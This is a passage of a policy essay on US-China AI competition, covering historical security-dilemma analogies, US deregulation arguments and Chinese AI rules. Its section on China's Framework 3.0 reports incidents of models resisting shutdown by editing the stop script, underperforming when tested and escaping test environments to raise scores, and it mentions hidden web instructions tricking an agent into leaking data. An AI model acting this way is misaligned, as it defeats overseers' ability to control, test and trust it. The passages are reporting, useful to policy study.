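In the games, the Chinese team also sometimes used force when American companies raced each other and neglected safety. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. A government that thinks its rival is careless may sabotage the rival's project without lowering its own safety standards, a response the chain leaves out.

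The evidence from these games is weak. It consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players already knew something about AI and its risks, and most sessions took place in Europe or the United States, so the way players portrayed China largely reflected Western ideas about it.

Surveys on the security dilemma have included Chinese respondents, though they did not ask about AI. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching experiments in the United States and China and found signs of the dilemma in both publics. Asking people to take the other side's perspective could backfire when they felt that it threatened their identity or goals, according to Quek's University of Hong Kong page. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) tested several reminders that theorists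 expect to calm fears, including that the dilemma works in both directions. The reminders did little to reduce perceived threat in either 2020 or 2023. But the reminders gave no evidence about what a rival was doing, so these results leave open whether credible facts about Chinese or American testing would change anyone's mind.

Governments usually decide in groups, which may make first impressions harder to shift. In another experiment, summarised on Kertzer's site, groups at first judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and then changed their view less when given new information.

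### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and over the next few years it destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning such weapons but changed its position in 1971. The text it then negotiated with the United States dropped the British provisions for inspections. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

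Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that by then the Soviet leadership had already approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, at the end of 1971. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites and broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect in 1975 until at least 1992.

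American agencies had given Moscow a reason to suspect cheating. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the 1969 announcement, messages sent through a double agent claimed that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. In 2000 Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former American diplomat, asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether the operation had spurred the Soviet programme.

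Milton Leitenberg has given the best-informed answers, but they support different conclusions. In 2012 he and Raymond Zilinskas published a history of the Soviet programme based on hundreds of interviews, documents and intelligence files. They concluded that Soviet officials appeared to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the disinformation had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former officials and programme scientists.

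Both conclusions can be right, because one is about how much anthrax the Soviet Union made and the other is about whether it would break the treaty. The history suggests that the belief played a small role in the decision to break the treaty. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. A small group of senior scientists, generals and defence-industry officials kept it going, and they had their own reasons to want it. Its weapons also did not look like an answer to an American threat, since the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska.

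Evidence against the belief also made no difference. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American programme could be, although that may not have reassured people who were successfully hiding a large programme of their own. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close its own programme, without success.

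Even if the belief didn't cause the violation, it could have served as an excuse. Because the programme was secret, Soviet leaders needed no public excuse, but they might have needed one for each other. The Central Committee papers that researchers obtained never mention the American disinformation, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, so they are little evidence of what officials told one another in 1971.

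Whatever effect this belief had, the Soviet officials who held it thought that the United States had promised restraint and was cheating, not that American laboratories handled germs carelessly. The Soviet programme had a serious accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, but neither account links it to what anyone believed about the Americans.

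The case still suggests how a government could come to doubt a rival's real restraint. American restraint was real and public, but the treaty gave neither side a way to check the other, and American agencies were themselves spreading evidence that the restraint was fake.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the supposed gap came from comparing planned American missiles with incorrect forecasts of Soviet ones.

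The forecasts also differed widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a secret memorandum from May 1961, lists what each part of the American intelligence community predicted in 1960.

| Forecast made by | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The actual number was four, according to CHISE's *Missile gap*.

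The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the military services also used the missile gap scare to push for bigger budgets. John F. Kennedy took up the issue in his 1958 Senate campaign. President Eisenhower knew from spy-plane photographs that the Soviet leader's boasts were false, but he would not reveal the evidence, and his reassurances convinced few people. For some who repeated it, the missile gap was a useful argument for things they already wanted.

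Honest analysts also overestimated the Soviet threat. CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes intelligence officers leaning towards the worst plausible case because underestimating a threat could lead to defeat. An analyst judging how careful a foreign AI laboratory is would have the same incentive. Feeling powerful may add to this bias. *The Damocles Delusion* concludes that it makes people see more threat, based on experiments in the United States and China and an analysis of what American foreign policy elites wrote during the Cold War. The United States was ahead in missiles throughout the missile gap scare.

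It is harder to settle whether the false estimate caused the American build-up. In a 1968 talking paper, released in its *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA said the official estimates "contributed" to the crisis but "did not cause it", though it was defending its own record. Stronger evidence for a causal role comes from Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's secretary of defense in January 1961. According to the military historian John Gresham, McNamara wanted to match the size of the new American missile force to the Soviet one. A false estimate of Soviet strength could therefore directly raise the number of missiles he ordered.

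McNamara examined satellite photographs within weeks of taking office, and in February he said there was no evidence of a large Soviet missile effort (Military Wiki). In September a new official estimate cut the number of operational Soviet missiles from between 140 and 200 to between 10 and 25, which was still too high, according to Weapons and Warfare. The missile gap was a belief about who was ahead, and satellite photographs could correct it because launchers are large and stand in the open.

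The build-up continued anyway, and the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1967 speech in San Francisco, McNamara conceded that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans in 1961. He explained that his department had planned for what the Soviet Union could build, with no evidence that it intended to build that much.

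## Has fear of China loosened American rules?

Opponents of American AI rules have cited China much as people who already wanted more missiles cited the missile gap. They have done so against a California bill, a presidential order, state laws in general and, in September 2026, a proposed slowdown. They usually argue that China is close behind or that America must stay ahead. A few have said that China would not accept the same limits. Hardly any have said in public that Chinese developers are careless, although the self-fulfilling argument starts from that belief.

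### The argument before AI safety

Technology companies were citing competition with China to argue against regulation before anyone proposed safety tests for AI models. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", as Transformer recounts. A year later his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, responded to calls to break up the company by saying that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up".

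The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, traced the argument through antitrust and privacy debates up to 2023. The privacy debate came closest to a charge of carelessness when opponents of American privacy rules said that Chinese companies had unlimited access to citizens' data, though China was by then passing a growing body of data protection law. In the antitrust debate, American companies kept warning that China would spare its own champions even after Beijing cracked down on Alibaba and Tencent. If their real concern had been how China treated its companies, they should have reacted to the crackdown.

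Twelve former defense officials also signed a letter warning that antitrust bills would hurt America in its technology race with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. President Biden took the opposite view in his 2021 order on competition, which called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies.

### California's SB 1047

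In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first American proposal to make companies test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, where campaigners warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Both claims are about who is ahead, and neither depends on whether Chinese laboratories test their models for safety.

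Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used for anything risky, and he did not give competition with China as a reason. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that made the race look much closer. If fear of China had been his main motive, he should have been less willing to sign a safety law in 2025 than in 2024. The campaign against SB 1047 may still have had some effect, since SB 53 requires much less of companies.

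### The repeal of Biden's order

The clearest loosening came in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. According to the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Trump's administration called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Trump then asked for a plan to keep America dominant in AI.

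David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, gave another reason. He said R1 had shown how competitive the race was, and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". This was the plainest appeal to reciprocity by any American official in these disputes. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so R1 can't have been the cause. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, saying the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. China was a convenient reason, though wanting to stay ahead of it may have been part of why Republicans disliked the order.

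The Biden administration also calculated every move on AI to keep China from winning the race, Axios reported. It restricted chip exports, but it also created the safety reporting requirement that Trump later removed. Both administrations feared losing to China but took opposite approaches to safety rules, so that fear alone cannot explain the repeal.

Three weeks after the repeal, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also warned European governments about authoritarian regimes that use AI for surveillance, propaganda and military power. Better testing in Chinese laboratories would not ease this fear, because it concerns what a hostile state would do with AI that works. In the race models, this fear corresponds to enmity.

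### What companies asked for, and the fight over state laws

Early in 2025 the US government asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. In its submission, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. One of those proposals asked for looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI also argued that differing state rules could undermine America's lead, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

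Anthropic cited China's progress too, and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. But it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. A company that thinks China is close can ask for more testing or less, so that belief alone does not determine what a government should do.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that America would lose the race without it. Senator Ted Cruz said that month that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Despite the warning about China, senators from both parties wanted their states to keep the power to regulate AI.

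The administration's Action Plan still discouraged state AI rules, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although a president can't repeal a state law by order. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also launched a campaign fund for the 2026 elections, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to back friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

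### September 2026

By September 2026 the debate was over whether to slow AI development at all. Amodei had called for pacing it, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly agreed. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump, asked about this in Ireland, said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that some regulation was necessary but did not say what kind.

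A day later Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI (Schwartz, 2026, *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails*). RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports that he also called fears that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Someone who believes that has no reason to slow down, even if China stops developing AI.

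Trump could also have argued that China wouldn't reciprocate, because it had rejected a slowdown too. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". But after President Xi Jinping's visit later that month, Trump cited America's lead, rather than any Chinese refusal, as his reason for not cooperating: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

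House Speaker Mike Johnson was more worried about America falling behind China. He said in an interview that China "will overlap us" if the government regulates AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he said that companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge. Yet he also expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*), so he does not seem to have thought Chinese restraint was impossible.

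Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told the Economic Club of New York in June that China getting ahead was the biggest risk in AI, above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He added that China was willing to talk only because America led. On social media he had also described the real threat to AI safety as "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", which defines safety by which country leads. By mid-September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing, according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). His openness is hard to reconcile with a belief that China has no interest in reducing any of those risks.

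Trump and Johnson both opposed a slowdown, although Trump believed America was far ahead and Johnson feared that China would overtake it. A large lead should make restraint easier, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model and as Amodei has argued. Yet Trump was no more open to rules than Johnson, which suggests that his view of the gap was not driving his position on safety.

None of this repealed a rule. Trump had signed an order in June asking developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. After he met technology executives at the end of September, the heads of six companies signed a further voluntary accord (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled, and Cruz hoped to return to it after the November elections, according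 to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The administration had added some voluntary oversight while refusing binding limits. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good, so Trump and Johnson were not following public opinion.

### Conviction or convenience

Transformer's account of the lobbying suggests that companies often found it useful to invoke China, whatever they believed about it. It cites a New Yorker report that Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

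The record of AI rules gives less support to that last claim. The ban on state laws failed despite the warnings about China, and the officials who ended SB 1047 and Biden's order had other reasons. Transformer and AI Now show that companies paid to spread the argument, but not that it changed any votes. The argument may have mattered more by discouraging people from proposing rules, but it is impossible to count rules that were never proposed.

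Abiri thinks this discouragement is the main effect. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a month of extra speed is always worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that once politicians accept this view, leniency looks like the only patriotic choice. Each country then removes safeguards to keep up with the others, which makes all of them more vulnerable. He calls this mutually assured deregulation.

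In Abiri's account, the outcome is similar to that of the self-fulfilling argument, but wanting to be first is enough to cause it, even if nobody misjudges how careful the rival is. That fits what American officials have said better than Tse's account, in which people believe the rival is careless. Tse may well be right about private conversations, where people speak more freely than they do at hearings.

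Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He identifies three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice:

- **A lead gained through speed will last.** He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Safety rules slow companies down.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though he notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules.
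- **The country is safer on balance if it races without them.** He replies that weaker oversight makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control more likely, and that these threaten the country that deregulated too.

The last reply is weaker than it seems because American rules do not bind Chinese companies, which publish the weights of their best models. If a dangerous capability spreads through those weights, American safeguards can delay access to it but can't prevent it.

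### The case for trading safety for speed

People who would accept some risk to keep the lead can argue that a rule slowing American laboratories reduces the danger from American models only. If the rule also lets China take the lead, the most powerful models will come from companies that American regulators can't inspect, and the Chinese government could use those models for surveillance, cyberattacks or war. Even a perfectly tested model could do great harm if a government used it that way.

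Amodei, who has worried about AI safety longer than most executives, made a similar argument to Congress in 2023. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, but argued that an American pause would hand the technology's power to adversaries who did not share American values. In a 2024 essay he favored an "entente", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Aschenbrenner argued that a large enough lead would also leave time for safety work later.

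This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on China being careless. In the invented example from the race models, it means valuing a safe win by the rival below about 8 out of 100, and at values that low, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Most people who reject the argument think either that a Chinese lead would be less disastrous than that or that an untested American system is more dangerous than the argument's supporters assume.

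The case for trading safety for speed also depends on a short lead mattering a great deal. Abiri argues that a small, unstable lead is a reason not to make that trade, since the advantage would soon disappear. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself would conclude the opposite, because being even a few weeks ahead at that moment could decide the contest. Bessent has talked as if defeat would be final. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If the administration shares his view, it no longer has the best reason to treat a few weeks as decisive.

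### What safety rules cost

Even if a lead over China would be decisive, that is no reason to drop a safety rule that barely affects the lead. Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such rules in a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, which mostly require large developers to disclose safety policies, test for catastrophic misuse and report what they find.

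Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests, and Alexander put their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the work itself, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer 1%. He added another 1% for possible later demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. If America could otherwise train a model ten times larger than China's best, the combined 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

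Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. By that estimate, a 2% increase in training costs sets America back about three to six days. He concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules might add up. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10% would make training about 2.6 times as expensive and set America back five to ten months.

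A delay of only a few days would answer the question that the race models left open. In the invented example with v at 20, haste is the better reply to a hasty rival only if a hasty developer would win about 65% of races against a careful one. Two equal competitors start at 50%, and a few days' delay is unlikely to shift the odds that far. The duties whose burden Alexander estimated are therefore worth keeping even if China is cutting corners, at least for someone who accepts the example's risks. A moratorium of many months could easily shift the odds that far, unless China stopped too. Johnson's warning about losing the edge is much more plausible as an objection to a moratorium than to required testing.

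Alexander based his estimate on American models being one to two years ahead, but by Raschka's count, the best model with public weights was only 93 days behind. The same delay therefore uses up more of the lead now. Money is also a poor measure of a rule that makes a company wait. The review in Trump's June order can last up to 30 days, almost a third of that 93-day gap. But it delays only outside access, and the company can keep using the model for its own research in the meantime. A rule that delayed training or internal use would reduce the lead much more than an equally long delay to release.

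Safety rules might even help America stay ahead, though nobody has measured the benefits. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they protect unreleased weights, which may make theft by Chinese spies harder. Alexander also thinks tracking where chips go would make them harder to smuggle, and that modest rules now could prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident.

Chip exports have a much larger effect. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if chip smuggling stopped, and about 10 times as much if it continued. If America sold China advanced chips, it would add only about twice as much. Yet Sacks opposed safety regulation while working to loosen export controls. He argues that winning means having the world run on American technology, and that it is better for Chinese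 AI to run on American chips than on homegrown ones. By that definition, a few days' delay in training a model matters little.

Rules on the everyday use of AI could matter more to competition with China. Alexander cites a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether the AI they use to make decisions discriminates. He thinks such rules could discourage small organizations from adopting AI, and that China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster. Anyone worried about losing to China would have reason to treat these laws differently from safety testing requirements for a handful of very large developers, but the House's ten-year ban would have blocked both.

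## What does the Chinese state require of AI developers?

China imposed binding rules on AI companies while the United States was still debating whether to have any. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must submit the model to the government, test its answers for banned content and label what it generates. Few of these requirements address the dangers people fear from a reckless race, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its operators' control. Chinese officials often discuss those dangers, but mostly in documents that do not bind companies.

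China has no general AI law. Instead, it has an amended Cybersecurity Law and separate rules for synthetic media and generative AI, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the Cybersecurity Law's new AI clause gives developers no new duties. Most of the rules that apply in practice come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, usually acting with other ministries.

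### Launching a chatbot

The rules apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers nearly every chatbot open to the public. A company launching one has four things to do:

1. It files its algorithm with the CAC, describing the service and attaching its own assessment of the risks.
2. It carries out a security assessment of its training data, its procedures and the model's answers to a set of test questions.
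3. It files the model. The provincial CAC office receives the assessment, the test questions and a list of blocked keywords, tries out the model and passes the case to the national office. A company that builds on another firm's approved model needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.
4. It labels what the chatbot produces, with a notice that users can see and a hidden mark in the data attached to each file.

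| Step | Rule | Who issued it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation (2022) | CAC and three other agencies | A warning, then a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Security assessment, model filing and registration | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | CAC and six other agencies | A warning, then suspension of the service |
| Test questions | National standard GB/T 45654 (2025) | National standards authorities | None of its own, but a poor result can sink the filing |
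| Labelling | Measures on labelling AI-generated content (2025) | CAC and three other agencies | Whatever other laws provide |

The largest fine for a missing algorithm filing is about $14,000, which would matter little to a big company, but suspension would hurt it far more. The CAC can also use the Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan for the worst failures to stop banned content.

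The test questions show most clearly what regulators look for. The national standard builds on 2024 guidance that told companies to write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Assessors test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A third set contains harmless questions on subjects such as Chinese politics and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China.

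Eight of the 31 risks are breaches of "core socialist values", starting with incitement to subvert the state. Nine are forms of discrimination, seven are harms to other people's rights, such as their privacy, and five are commercial offences. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list has no entry for weapons or loss of control. The 2024 guidance did include a general request that developers watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test questions or pass mark for these risks. The national standards that followed also dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

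The CAC enforces the rules. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. The targets included services that had skipped the filing process and tools that made fake nude pictures. There appears to be no public report of the CAC blocking a model because of a dangerous capability.

The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore run a powerful new model internally for months without taking any of these steps. This leaves a risk of loss of control, because a model can break out of a test environment long before its public release.

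### Companions, children and research

*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (Concordia AI, 2026) describes two sets of rules from April 2026 that go beyond chatbot content. The first, issued by the CAC and four other agencies, covers AI companions and took effect on 15 July. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, must get parental consent for users under 14, and must provide different modes for different age groups. If a user seems to be in serious danger, for example of suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

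The regulators' December 2025 draft was stricter. It would have required a human to take over the conversation in such cases, and it covered every human-like AI, while the final version covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Concordia AI thinks the regulators dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, while strengthening protections for children.

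The other set of rules comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies. It requires companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects also need a review by outside experts. A draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that exception. Unlike the chatbot rules, these rules cover research that never becomes a public product. They could make companies think about dangerous capabilities early, though this depends largely on review standards that officials are still developing. A committee may also approve most projects if its company wants to launch quickly.

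### Which standards bind

Much of the technical detail comes from a standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). Chinese national standards coded GB are compulsory, and those coded GB/T are recommendations. The labelling standard is compulsory. The standard for testing chatbots is a recommendation, but the CAC decides whether a filing is good enough, so a company that ignores the standard takes a large risk.

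TC260 also publishes guides and frameworks with less force than either, including its best-known document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told state television that the framework is guidance rather than compulsory law, but that regulators can measure companies against it, according to 杭州网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The committee works closely with the CAC, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

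In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Its vice-chairs include people from the police, the industry ministry's think tank and the national cyber emergency team. At its first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for work towards countries recognising one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI has since joined the group, so it knows the work well but has a stake in the group's success.

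TC260's priorities for 2026 are more practical. They are risk grading for AI applications, assessments of companies' security maturity, human-like chat services, AI agents, safety guardrails, and data protection. Loss of control and biological misuse are not separate items, though work on agents and guardrails could cover parts of both.

OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate a user's computer, made AI agents an urgent issue when it spread quickly in China early in 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its database of software flaws on 5 February. In March the cyber emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data, and the Ministry of State Security published what it called a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a guide covering the program from installation to removal. Chinese agencies can evidently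 act within weeks when they see a danger in a product already in use.

The committee followed this with a 90-page report on agents, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on how much an agent may do by itself and ways for people to step in. Concordia AI reads those measures as showing some concern about losing human control.

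### The Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 with its own English translation, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces. It separated risks within AI systems from risks that arise from their use. TC260 listed the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans, and warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called this a substantial treatment of frontier risks.

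Version 2.0, released a year later, added principles for grading risks, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains, and a new governing principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called the change a "major leap" because the framework now aimed to keep the technology under human control as well as to prevent particular harms. TC260 also worried that extremists and terrorists could extract knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from a model if developers did not control what went into it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models. The concern about open-source models is awkward for China because its leading developers publish their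 weights.

Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 14 September 2026, at the opening of national cybersecurity week. TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its biggest change is the attention it gives to agents, which have their own risk category and an appendix on managing them.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete about loss of control than its predecessors. In 2024 TC260 described loss of control as something that might happen, but the 2026 framework cites incidents. A boxed passage describes models that refused to shut down and changed or disabled the script meant to stop them. Other models did worse on purpose when they detected that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. The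 preface notes that AI has started to improve itself, and raises the question of whether its speed and direction could go beyond what people can foresee and control.

In version 3.0, TC260 also warns that users can remove the safeguards from models with public weights and that developers cannot update every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders can't easily check safety rules that the company alone designs. Both criticisms are fair. But the document also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they threaten the supply of chips and software. An American reader who judged the document by that entry alone would conclude that *anquan* here just means national advantage.

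The framework's general principles do not make clear how to weigh innovation against safety. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" but also wants quick action against risks to human survival. It recommends studying common international rules for catastrophic risk but sets no threshold at which a Chinese developer would have to stop. The framework's effect will depend on whether TC260 turns it into standards and whether the CAC uses those standards when it reviews a model.

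Officials admit that the tests behind these requirements are incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's technical centre, said that regulators urgently need regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden flaws in open-source components and weak safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another official described the intended system as self-assessment by companies, verification by outside testers and spot checks by regulators.

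### What officials put first

President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. This was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. It is unclear whether he meant loss of control in the sense that AI safety researchers use.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a CAC official, named five main challenges for AI: technical flaws, sudden jumps in capability, the rapid spread of agents, misuse, and the "technological hegemony" of certain countries. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that, in discussing sudden jumps in capability, she said recent incidents at large technology companies warranted high vigilance about extreme loss of control. She also said that AI lowers the barrier to entry in biology and genetics, but she presented this as a danger to research ethics and did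 not mention weapons.

Less than two weeks later, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that put the risks in a different order. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives his list:

- Threats to political security, as hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
- Cyberattacks, for which he names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
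- Espionage and leaks, including through Chinese users of foreign AI products.
- Monopoly, by which he means countries that use export controls and closed models to hold others back.
- Strain on government and society, from biased algorithms to unclear legal responsibility.
- Changes in warfare.

Loss of control is not on the list. Chen runs an intelligence service, so one would expect him to think first about enemies, and his essay does not set the rules for developers. But his concern about the American models is that they are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He does not say in that passage that American laboratories test them badly, so better evidence that the laboratories are careful would not answer his concern. In Cowhig's English translation (2026), Chen also calls innovation the primary driving force and security the "baseline requirement", which is close to TC260's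 ordering.

The clearest official ranking of loss of control comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, which helps write standards and tests models. In a November 2025 report, CAICT proposed prioritizing risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it rated data leaks by chatbots in some industries a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. It rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority because the harm could be very severe but is unlikely in the near term. It still recommended monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

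CAICT's reasons for this ranking have nothing to do with the United States, so the self-fulfilling argument can't explain it.

The same report found that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods, but foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests check more for compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not mention biological, chemical or nuclear risks, which CAICT's president had previously called important.

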